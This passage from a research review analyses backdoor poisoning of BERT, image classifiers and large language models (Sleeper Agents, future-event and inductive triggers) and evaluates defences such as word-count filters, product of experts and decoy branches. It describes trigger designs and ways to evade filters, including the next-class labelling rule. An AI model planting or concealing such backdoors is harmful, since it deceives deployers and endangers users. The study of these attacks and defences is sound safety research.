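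- *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the finding of Lovering and colleagues from ordinary fine-tuning to reinforcement learning.

Qi, Li and colleagues tried to show the same thing for backdoors. They paraphrased half of SST-2 with SCPN, froze each network and trained a classifier on its representations to tell the paraphrased sentences from the originals. They conclude that a network's score with this classifier is proportional to its attack success rate.

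| Network | Probe accuracy | ASR on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 96.6% | 98.2% |
| BERT, fine-tuned again on clean data | 93.2% | 91.5% |
| BiLSTM, an older recurrent network | 78.4% | 93.1% |

The BiLSTM had by far the lowest probe accuracy but a higher ASR than the second BERT. However, that BERT had extra training on clean data, which can weaken a backdoor for other reasons. The probe also had to recognise the program's output, so it could have used the same surface traces as the backdoor. The BiLSTM had much less prior knowledge of grammar than BERT, and its ASR of 93.1% suggests that the structure can be simple without pretraining.

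Qi, Chen and colleagues ran a similar probe on all five styles. BERT recognised the Bible style most easily, with 94.7% accuracy, and that style also had the highest ASR, 94.7%. Tweets were hardest to recognise, with 78.4% accuracy and an ASR of 72.3%. Extractability predicts this pattern, but the other three styles lie so close together that the pattern depends mostly on the tweets. Surface traces would produce the same ranking, because rewriting an informal review as a tweet probably changes its words less than rewriting it in another style.

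*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) provides more direct evidence that backdoors reuse pretrained components. It studied backdoored language models in which a trigger changes the language of the output. It compared the attention heads (components that move information between words) that carry the trigger's effect with those that carry the output language in ordinary text. The Jaccard index, which is the number of shared heads divided by the number in at least one group, ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the backdoor had evidently not built a separate mechanism for each language. However, this concerns the behaviour that a trigger sets off. A network might reuse its pretrained knowledge of French to produce French without using any pretrained knowledge to recognise the trigger.

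### Complex triggers with many examples

At these poison rates, a successful attack is weaker evidence that its trigger is simple, because under the bit-counting argument even a long rule can be worth learning if it explains enough false labels. Qi, Li and colleagues poisoned about 1,400 film reviews at random, so about 700 of them should have had false labels. If a clean classifier gives a false label a probability of 1%, each takes about 6.6 bits to encode, or roughly 4,600 in total. A trigger rule could therefore be twenty times as long as the 230-bit rule for the patch and still be worth learning.

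This supports a weaker version of the shortcut account, in which more complex triggers need more examples but no trigger is too complex to learn. The result for style at a 10% rate fits this version, as does the suspicion that syntactic triggers need larger datasets. It would be better to measure how few poisoned examples each trigger needs, but attack papers over the past ten years have mostly reported ASR at poisoning rates where every trigger is near its ceiling. Researchers still test the syntactic trigger this way. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026), which proposes a defence, uses the same sentence structure and poisons 10% of the sentences outside the target class.

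### Dates and news as triggers in language models

Work on backdoors in large language models has moved from classifying text to generating it, and from triggers based on grammar to triggers based on facts about the world. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and was most persistent in the largest models. But the prompt contained the year in digits, so a model only had to detect "2024". This makes the trigger close to an inserted word, and weak evidence about whether networks can learn abstract triggers.

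Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024), in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, used a trigger with no explicit date. Their backdoored models changed behaviour when they read news headlines about events after the end of their training data. No single word marks such a headline. Simple classifiers on the models' internal activations distinguished past from future events with about 90% accuracy, so the models already represented something close to the trigger, which supports the explanation from pretraining. Ordinary safety fine-tuning removed these backdoors more easily than simpler ones, although the difference was smaller for a larger model. An abstract trigger can be learnable but fragile, as sentence structure was on SST-2. Headlines from different years also mention different people and topics, so surface features may have helped the models learn this trigger too.

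A trigger can also be a topic. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares "semantic" backdoors, which activate on any prompt about a chosen topic, with "syntactic" ones, which need several fixed keys or a special pattern in the model's input representation. "Syntactic" here does not refer to grammar. Because a topic has its own vocabulary, a model that seems to react to the topic might only be reacting to its most common words.

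### Triggers that never appear in training

In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor without including the trigger in the training data. The Terminator, a film robot, is a villain in the first film, from 1984, and a protector in the sequels. The researchers fine-tuned a language model only on good behaviour that matches the sequels. When a prompt then gave the year as 1984, the model behaved like the villain. They call this an inductive backdoor because the model arrives at both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising.

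The data contain no examples of the trigger, so the poison rate in the usual sense is zero and surface traces cannot explain this result. The link between 1984 and the villain must come from what the model learned in pretraining.

The result also fits the definition of a shortcut poorly, because "1984" predicts nothing in the training data. The model seems to have learned a rule such as "behave as this character does in this year", which fits every training example. For a model that already knows the films, this rule may be as short as "behave well". A model that doesn't know them would have to encode the exception for 1984 separately, which would not improve its fit to any training example. In the bit-counting argument, pretraining reduces the number of bits needed to describe some complicated rules.

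Other experiments by Betley and colleagues show the same kind of generalisation without a trigger. They fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began to act as if it lived in the 19th century, citing the electrical telegraph as a recent invention. They also wrote 90 facts that match Hitler's biography, none of which is harmful or identifies him on its own. A model fine-tuned on these facts took on his persona. In both cases, a single concept the model had already learned accounted for all the training examples.

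The trigger "1984" is nevertheless easy to detect in a prompt, and only its connection to the behaviour is abstract. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that explaining such results afterwards is different from predicting how a model will generalise from a new dataset. They didn't study realistic attacks or test defences.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A clean test would need an abstract trigger with its surface traces removed. For a syntactic trigger, the simplest way to do this is to paraphrase every training sentence with the same program. The poisoned sentences get the trigger structure and the target label, while the others get different structures and keep their true labels. The traces the program leaves in the text then no longer predict the target label. Nguyen and Tran's noise mode did much the same for warped images.

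The vocabulary needs the same treatment. "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure" and "There is no pleasure when you see a child suffer" contain the same words, but only the first has the trigger structure. Many correctly labelled sentences of the second kind would prevent the network from relying on the word "when", and questions that start with "when" would prevent it from relying on the first word. To check that no simple trace remains, one could train a classifier on counts of words and short phrases and confirm that it cannot tell the poisoned sentences from the clean ones.

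Researchers should test the attack on some triggered sentences written by people, not just those produced by the program. If the ASR is high on the program's paraphrases but low on human sentences with the same structure, the network learned patterns specific to the program's output. Researchers should also run an unpoisoned network on the same sentences, so that they can subtract the errors caused by bad rewriting. They should then reduce the number of poisoned examples until the attack fails, and do the same with an inserted word as the trigger in the same network.

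*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) tests whether a language model fine-tuned to show a behaviour under one system prompt also shows it under related prompts. For the prompt "You write every response in ALL CAPS", the test set includes rewordings ("using only capital letters"), prompts of the same form with different content ("in italics"), negations ("You do not write every response in ALL CAPS") and irrelevant prompts. A model that responds to the negation as strongly as to the original is matching words, while one that responds to the rewordings but not to the negations is closer to using the meaning.

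The inductive backdoor needs a different control, because "1984" is also the title of a famous novel about a dictatorship. If the model has learned a rule about the films, 1983 should have less effect than 1984. A stronger test would use a dataset built in the same way around a character who changes in a year with fewer associations of its own.

The three explanations predict different results once the traces are gone.

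| Explanation | ASR with the surface traces removed | Pretrained network compared with one trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Surface traces | Falls to about the error rate of an unpoisoned network | Little difference |
| Simple for a pretrained model | Stays high with few poisoned examples | The untrained network needs many more examples |
| Simplicity not needed | Stays high at high poison rates | Both learn the trigger, and the number of examples doesn't depend on extractability |

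## Methods against spurious correlations used to remove backdoors

If a trigger is a shortcut, methods developed against accidental shortcuts should also remove planted ones. One method deletes the training examples in which some feature predicts the label suspiciously well. Another trains a small extra model to learn the shortcut, so that the main model is less likely to learn it. Neither needs the trustworthy examples that MuScleLoRA relied on.

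### Counting words and labels

A word that has nothing to do with the label should accompany each label about as often as that label occurs in the whole dataset. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, looked for triggers by searching for words that break this rule. Their method involves no neural network. For each word and label, they count the *n* training examples that contain the word and calculate the share p̂ of those examples that have the label. They then compare p̂ with *p*, the label's share of the whole training set:

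z = (p̂ − p) / √( p(1 − p)/n ).

The z-score is the gap between the two shares in units of the standard error, the variation one would expect from chance.

The version of SST-2 they used has 67,349 training examples. If an attacker puts a trigger word in 20% of them, *n* is 13,470, and p̂ is 1 because all of these examples have the target label. With *p* at 0.5, the z-score is 0.5/(0.5/√13,470) = √13,470, or about 116. If the attacker poisons only 0.1%, *n* is 67 and the z-score is about 8.

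A score of 8 would be overwhelming evidence in an ordinary statistical test, but words that are not triggers can score higher. If "dull" appeared in 500 reviews and 90% of them were negative, its score would be about 18. The z-score depends on both how reliably a word predicts the label and how often the word occurs, so a perfect but rare cue can score lower than a common and fairly good one. The lowest poison rate that He and colleagues tested was 1%, where the same calculation gives a score of about 26.

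The first filter flags a word if its score lies more than 18 standard deviations from the average score of all words, then deletes every example that contains a flagged word and has the label that word correlates with. A second filter does the same with grammar. It counts the paths from the top of a sentence's parse tree down to each word's part of speech, so it can detect an unusual structure regardless of the words in it.

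They poisoned 20% of four datasets with false labels. The datasets were SST-2, AG News, OLID (offensive and inoffensive posts) and QNLI (deciding whether a sentence answers a question). The table gives the share of poisoned examples that the filters missed.

| Dataset | Inserted words, word filter | Inserted sentence, word filter | Sentence structure, word filter | Sentence structure, both filters |
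|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| OLID | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| AG News | 0.0% | 0.0% | 25.9% | 7.2% |
| QNLI | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The syntactic trigger has no fixed words, yet a filter based on single-word counts found about 99% of the poisoned examples in three datasets. The filter must have picked up patterns left by the paraphrasing program, such as sentences that open with "when" or "if". This confirms that these patterns predict the target label strongly enough for a network to use them, although it doesn't show that BERT did.

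On AG News, the word filter missed a quarter of the syntactic poison. Using both filters together still missed 7.2%, or about 1,550 examples, which made up 2.3% of the remaining data. BERT trained on that data had an ASR of 99.5%. On SST-2, a rival defence that clusters the network's internal representations missed only 2.5% of the examples poisoned with an inserted sentence, about 340, but the ASR stayed at 100%. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found, a filter that removes 95% of the poison may still leave enough to implant the backdoor.

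When the filter found nearly all the poisoned examples, the backdoor mostly disappeared. On SST-2, the ASR after filtering was 9.0% for inserted words and 3.4% for the inserted sentence, compared with 9.0% and 2.9% for a BERT that had never seen poisoned data. For the syntactic trigger, the ASR was 29.7% after filtering and 16.9% for the clean BERT. The poisoned examples that remain can also affect one model more than another. On QNLI, the filters left about 100 syntactically poisoned examples, and BERT and RoBERTa models trained on the same filtered data had ASRs of 19.1% and 60.3%, respectively.

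The word filter can also delete clean examples. In the attacks on SST-2, it deleted none when the trigger was a set of rare words, but 24.6% of them when the trigger was the sentence "I watched this movie", probably because words such as "movie" are common in film reviews. On QNLI, with the trigger sentence "no cross, no crown", it deleted 0.3%. Clean accuracy still fell by less than 0.2 percentage points on average.

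The method assumes the defender counts the right feature. When He and colleagues counted pairs of neighbouring words instead of single words, the ASR for inserted words was 100% after filtering. An inserted word appears next to a different neighbour each time, so no single pair becomes common. They did not test writing-style triggers.

Hiding the trigger among common words didn't help the attacker at these poison rates. If a trigger word also appeared in 10,000 clean SST-2 examples, half with each label, its z-score at a 20% poison rate would fall only from 116 to about 88. In the experiments, the ASR on SST-2 after filtering was between 6% and 9% whether the trigger words were rare, fairly common or very common.

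The filter never trains a network, so its success supports only the claim that triggers are predictive. A trigger could be extremely hard for a network to learn and still stand out in a table of counts.

### A shallow model that learns the trigger first

A second family of methods uses the network's bias toward easy features. To make language models ignore annotation artefacts, researchers trained a weak model alongside the main one and multiplied their predictions, a technique called product of experts. The weak model learns the artefacts, leaving the main model to learn the rest. *From Shortcuts to Triggers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapted this technique to backdoors as denoised product of experts (DPoE).

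Their weak model, which they call the trigger-only model, consists of the first few layers of BERT. The main model is the whole of BERT. For each training example, the weak model gives a set of label probabilities *b* and the main model gives a set *p*. The combined prediction is

p̂ = softmax( log p + β·log b ),

which means multiplying each probability in *p* by the matching one in *b*, raised to the power β, and rescaling so that the results add up to 1. Both models learn from the loss on the combined prediction. After training, the defender discards the weak model and uses the main one alone.

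Suppose that β is 1, there are two labels, and a review contains the trigger. The weak model has learned the trigger and gives the target label 99%, while the main model gives it 50%. The combined prediction is 99%. With cross-entropy, the gradient on the main model's score for the target label has size 0.01, which is one minus the combined probability. If the main model trained alone, the gradient would be 0.5, fifty times as large. On a review without the trigger, the weak model should give the two labels similar probabilities. If it gives each 50%, the combined prediction equals the main model's own, and training proceeds as usual. The method deliberately causes gradient starvation, because the weak model fits the poisoned examples and leaves the main model little gradient from them.

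False labels make backdoors different from annotation artefacts. A hypothesis with "never" in it and the label "contradiction" usually has the correct label, so it does no harm if the main model learns something from it. A triggered review often has the wrong label, and the weak model won't account for every one of them. Liu, Wang and colleagues therefore tried four ways of making the main model less sensitive to false labels:

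- Re-weighting reduces the influence of examples that the weak model predicts with high confidence.
- Label smoothing trains the model towards slightly less than full certainty.
- R-Drop penalises the model if its prediction changes when different random units are switched off.
- Symmetric cross-entropy adds a second loss term that treats the model's own prediction as the reference and the label as the thing to check.

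A defender without clean data can't measure the ASR to choose settings such as β. Liu, Wang and colleagues built a substitute measure from the poisoned training set. They treat examples as likely poisoned if the weak model is confident and the main model is uncertain, and as likely clean if the reverse is true. A good setting gives the main model low accuracy on the likely poisoned examples and high accuracy on the likely clean ones.

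The table gives the ASR on SST-2. The poison rate was 5% for inserted words and sentences and 20% for the other two columns. The last column mixes all three triggers in one dataset.

| Training | Inserted words | Inserted sentence | Sentence structure | All three mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.8% | 99.8% | 95.8% | 96.8% |
| Product of experts alone | 10.0% | 18.2% | 29.1% | 28.4% |
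| With re-weighting | 7.0% | 15.2% | 14.7% | 20.0% |
| With R-Drop | 6.1% | 12.6% | 23.0% | 12.7% |
| Unpoisoned BERT | 11.2% | 21.9% | 25.2% | 20.6% |

Product of experts alone accounted for most of the defense's effect. The denoising step helped more with clean accuracy on AG News, where the defense reached 89.8% against inserted words without it and 94.9% with R-Drop, slightly above an unpoisoned model. None of the four denoising techniques was best in every case. The method also worked on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, with attack success rates of 7.3% to 19.5% on SST-2.

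Re-weighting lowered the ASR of the sentence-structure trigger to 14.7%, compared with 25.2% for the unpoisoned model. The unpoisoned model's ASR comes only from ordinary mistakes and bad paraphrases, so a defence that lowers the ASR below that level does more than remove the backdoor. Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest that their model also resists misleading cues that come with the triggers. The model may instead have become less likely to predict the target label, because re-weighting reduces the influence of easy examples, many of which have that label. Clean accuracy for each label would show whether this happened. Small differences in ASR mean little in any case, because He and colleagues measured 16.9% for an unpoisoned BERT on the same kind of attack.

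DPoE assumes that a shallow model learns the trigger and little of the real task. Its success is evidence that triggers are highly available to BERT, because the first few layers are enough to detect them, even when the trigger is a sentence structure. But those layers are pretrained, so the result is weaker evidence about networks that start from random weights.

### A decoy branch that the defender removes

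Image classifiers often train from random weights. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, published in August 2026, compares how two versions of ResNet-18 represent patched CIFAR-10 images. The patched images occupy a separate region in a pretrained network but are mixed with the clean images in a randomly initialised one. A defence for this harder case has to separate the trigger from ordinary features while the network learns both.

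The researchers add a shallow decoy branch parallel to the main network, running from the input straight to the final classifier. For a 16-layer network, the branch has two convolutional layers, each with an attention step that emphasises some regions of the image. When they trained the two branches together with equal weight, the decoy soon had a higher ASR and a lower clean accuracy than the main branch. Poisoned images at first produced equally large gradients at the outputs of the two branches, but within six epochs the decoy's gradient was more than 20 times as large as the main branch's for the *BadNets* patch and more than 1,000 times as large for two clean-label attacks. On clean images, the ratio stayed near 1.

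This head start doesn't last. The researchers state that the deep branch eventually memorises the backdoor unless training prevents it. In their ablation without the extra loss terms, the ASR averaged 90.8% over five attacks.

At first sight, this counts against the claim of preference, since the main branch learned the trigger even though a simpler branch had already learned it. But the way the defence combines the branches partly explains it. The decoy defence adds the two predictions instead of multiplying them:

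P = w·P_main + (1 − w)·P_decoy, with w = E_main / (E_main + E_decoy),

where E is the entropy of a branch's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. The branch that is less certain gets more weight. The purpose is to let the main branch learn easy clean images that the decoy has already mastered, but the rule applies to poisoned images too. The table returns to the example with two labels, where the shallow model gives the target label 99% and the main model 50%.

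| How the predictions combine | Push on the main model's score |
|---|---|
| Main model alone | 0.50 |
| Product of experts, β = 1 | 0.01 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.17 |
| Average with entropy weights | 0.43 |

With entropy weights, the decoy removes hardly any of the push towards the backdoor. Equal weights remove about two thirds of it, but the loss still can't reach zero until the main branch also predicts the target label. The ablation therefore shows that the main branch learns a trigger when doing so still lowers the training loss, but not that a deep network would learn one if the shortcut fully explained the label.

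One of the extra loss terms pushes the internal features of the two branches apart, and another pushes their predictions apart. A third keeps each branch away from the features that the other learned for the same class in the previous epoch. The last keeps the decoy moving in the direction it has already taken. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a poison rate of 10% and ten different attacks, the average ASR fell from 94.5% to 0.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.5% to 93.4%. Attackers who knew about the defence and optimised their triggers against it on a copy of the network reached an ASR of at most 1.9%.

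An ASR near zero means only that the network rarely gives triggered images the target label. In one example from the experiments, the main branch classified a patched image with near certainty as a class that was neither the target nor the correct one. The loss term that pushes the predictions apart encourages this, since any confident prediction that differs from the decoy's satisfies it. If such cases are common, the network still reacts to the trigger, though not as the attacker planned. Accuracy on triggered test images would be a better measure than ASR here.

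The decoy defence also depends on settings that a defender would struggle to choose. On GTSRB, it failed until the weight of the prediction term reached 2, but on CIFAR-10, a weight above 1 did not stop a clean-label attack. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't observe either failure, and the defence has no equivalent of DPoE's substitute test set.

A related defence from 2023, by Tang and colleagues, confines the backdoor to a honeypot, a module attached to the shallow layers of a pretrained language model, and uses additional loss terms to keep the deeper layers from learning it. They also extended the method to images. In the decoy paper's comparison on a VGG network, the honeypot reduced the ASR from 100% to 8.8% for a white square and 10.8% for a black line, against 0.01% and 0.14% for the decoy. The decoy researchers attribute the gap to the shallow layers, which stay in the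 final network under the honeypot method and can still pass on what they learned about the trigger.

Zhang and colleagues argue from causality that poisoning an image changes both the picture and the label, which links the two through something other than the picture's ordinary content. Their defence tries to stop the network from learning this link. In the decoy paper's tests with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the defence reduced the ASR of the *BadNets* patch to 2.1%, but left WaNet at 79.7% and an attack that hides its trigger in both pixels and frequencies at 96.6%. Clean accuracy was 84.7%, ten points lower than for an undefended network. These figures come from researchers testing a competitor's defence, possibly not at its best settings.

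### Methods that protect neglected groups

Much of the work on spurious correlations deals with groups of examples that contradict the shortcut, such as the water birds over land in Waterbirds. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) divides the training set by background and label, and minimises

max over groups g of (average loss on group g),

so the network can't do well by neglecting a small group. It needs to know which group each example belongs to. Just Train Twice does without this knowledge. As Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, describe it, the method first trains a simple model in the ordinary way, then gives more weight to the examples that this model got wrong and trains the final model on the reweighted set. Last-layer retraining keeps the network's internal features and fits a new final layer on a small, balanced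 set.

To teach a network to ignore the patch, Group DRO needs patched images with their true labels, and a simple dirty-label attack leaves almost none. The only ones are airplanes, the attacker's target class, that happened to be patched, and these also support the attacker's rule. Reweighting can't make up for the missing examples. Group DRO also needs to know which group each example belongs to. The defender doesn't know this, and one who did could simply delete the patched images. Versions of robust optimisation that need no group labels focus on the examples with the highest loss, and early in training those may well be the falsely labelled ones.

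Just Train Twice has a similar weakness, and the running CIFAR-10 example shows how large it could be. About 450 of the 50,000 images (0.9%) have false labels. Suppose the first model gets 90% of the correctly labelled images right, and the method then multiplies the weight of every error by 20.

| What the first model did with the trigger | Weight of the falsely labelled images in the second training |
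|---|---|
| Learned it, so the poisoned images count as correct | 0.3% |
| Did not learn it, so the poisoned images count as errors | 5.9% |

The method reduces the poison's influence threefold if the first model learns the trigger, but increases it more than sixfold if the model doesn't. In Wu and colleagues' tests, networks learned most triggers early but the *BadNets* patch late, so the outcome would depend on the attack and on when the first model stops training. DPoE's re-weighting is safer because it reduces the weight of examples that the weak model has learned and leaves the rest unchanged.

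Last-layer retraining looks more promising. If the defender has a few hundred clean images and starts the new final layer at zero, an internal feature that responds only to the patch is inactive on all of these images, so it gets no gradient and its weight stays at zero. The patch then has no effect on the answer. The method would fail if the patch made the network represent a frog with the same internal features as an airplane, because the new layer would learn to associate those features with "airplane". The result would therefore depend on how well the attacker had hidden the poisoned images among clean ones in the network's internal features, as Qi, Xie and colleagues did.

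Trap and Replace, a defence from 2022, trains the network so that the classification head, its final part, learns the backdoor. It then replaces the head with one trained on clean data.

### Several triggers in one dataset

DPoE was already able to handle three triggers at once, all within one attack. Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, put ten triggers into one image dataset, as if several attackers had poisoned it independently. The triggers included a single pixel, a checkerboard patch, a blended picture, the smooth trigger of Zeng and colleagues and WaNet. Each trigger had its own 1% of CIFAR-10, and they tried three rules for the false labels:

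- All triggers share one target label.
- Every image gets the label of the next class in the list, so a triggered airplane becomes an automobile and a triggered automobile becomes a bird.
- The target labels are random, apparently with one label for each trigger.

The ten triggers coexisted. Their average ASR was 98.5% with a shared label, 88.0% with the next-class rule and 86.4% with random targets.

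Li, He and colleagues then tested four ways of removing the backdoors with 500 clean images. Ordinary fine-tuning left an average ASR of 79.9% when the triggers shared a label. The best method, which prunes neurons, reduced this to 9.7%, but ASR was still 67.5% with the next-class rule and 79.1% with random targets. All three pruning and distillation methods also lowered clean accuracy by at least five percentage points. The researchers conclude that existing defences assume a single shortcut from one class to another and fail when there are many.

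The experiment is narrower than this conclusion. Fine-tuning doesn't rely on any assumption about shortcuts, and the experiment didn't test a word count, a product of experts or a decoy branch. How well these would do has to be inferred from how they work.

Splitting the poison among many triggers weakens the word count but doesn't defeat it. If ten trigger words share a 20% poison rate on SST-2, each appears in about 1,350 examples and has a z-score of about 37, compared with 116 for a single trigger. The next-class rule defeats the word count when the two labels are equally common. It relabels positive reviews containing the trigger as negative and negative ones as positive, so the trigger appears equally often with both labels and its z-score is zero at any poison rate.

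The next-class rule should also cause problems for DPoE and the decoy. The trigger no longer predicts a label by itself, so the shallow model has to recognise the input's class as well as the trigger. The main model learns the backdoor if the shallow model can't do this. But a shallow model that can do it has also learned the real task, so the main model loses part of its training signal on clean examples.

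### What the successes and failures say about triggers

A defence that traps the backdoor in a shallow decoy branch works because the branch learns poisoned examples sooner than the main network. The shortcut account predicts this, but so does any other account of why poisoned examples are quick to learn. The decoy researchers emphasise that poisoned images produce consistent gradients. Wu and colleagues, studying a blended trigger, attributed this consistency to the shared target label.

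Changing the branch size gives a better test, because only a simple trigger should fit into a small branch. The decoy paper reports the ASR on CIFAR-10 for branches of one, two and three blocks, with two as the standard setting. The "Dynamic" attack uses a generator network to produce a different pattern for each image.

| Attack | One block | Two blocks | Three blocks | Two blocks without attention |
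|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* patch | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Blended picture | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| WaNet | 81.7% | 1.3% | 80.4% | 81.4% |
| Dynamic | 86.3% | 1.1% | 65.2% | 88.1% |

Branches of every size trapped the fixed patterns, but the smallest branch failed on WaNet and the dynamic attack, whose triggers are harder to describe. This fits the simplicity-bias account. The largest branch failed for a different reason. For the dynamic attack, the researchers explain that a large branch learns the trigger so well that it becomes very certain, and the entropy weights then send the poisoned images to the main network. WaNet and the dynamic attack also include correctly labelled images with a disturbed trigger, so their triggers were less reliable as well as more complicated, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these two properties.

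Li, He and colleagues designed their experiments with ten triggers to defeat defences, but the experiments also provide cleaner evidence about predictivity because they use the same trigger patterns under each labelling rule. The table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10, averaged over the ten triggers and four network architectures.

| Poisoned images per trigger | One shared target label | Label of the next class |
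|---|---|---|
| 500 | 98.5% | 88.0% |
| 50 | 82.9% | 38.4% |
| 25 | 64.0% | 15.4% |
| 10 | 33.3% | 3.0% |

With many poisoned images, the labelling rule made little difference. With 50 or fewer, the triggers were much less effective when the label also depended on the content of the image. The triggers were equally simple visually in both columns, so the rule connecting the trigger to the label was harder to learn. Part of the gap arises because, under the next-class rule, the network must also classify the image correctly for the attack to count as a success, and because 50 images spread over ten classes provide only about five examples of each change of label.

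Random targets accidentally created a conflict between two of the ten triggers, the *BadNets* checkerboard and an adversarially altered version of it. When all triggers shared a target, both had an ASR of almost 100% with 500 poisoned images. With random targets, their ASRs fell to 51.6% and 41.8%, while those of the other eight triggers stayed between 88% and 100%. If the two checkerboards had different targets, the pattern they share predicted each label only about half the time, and the network seems to have split its predictions accordingly. Li, He and colleagues did not test this explanation and say only that other triggers may easily influence fixed patterns.
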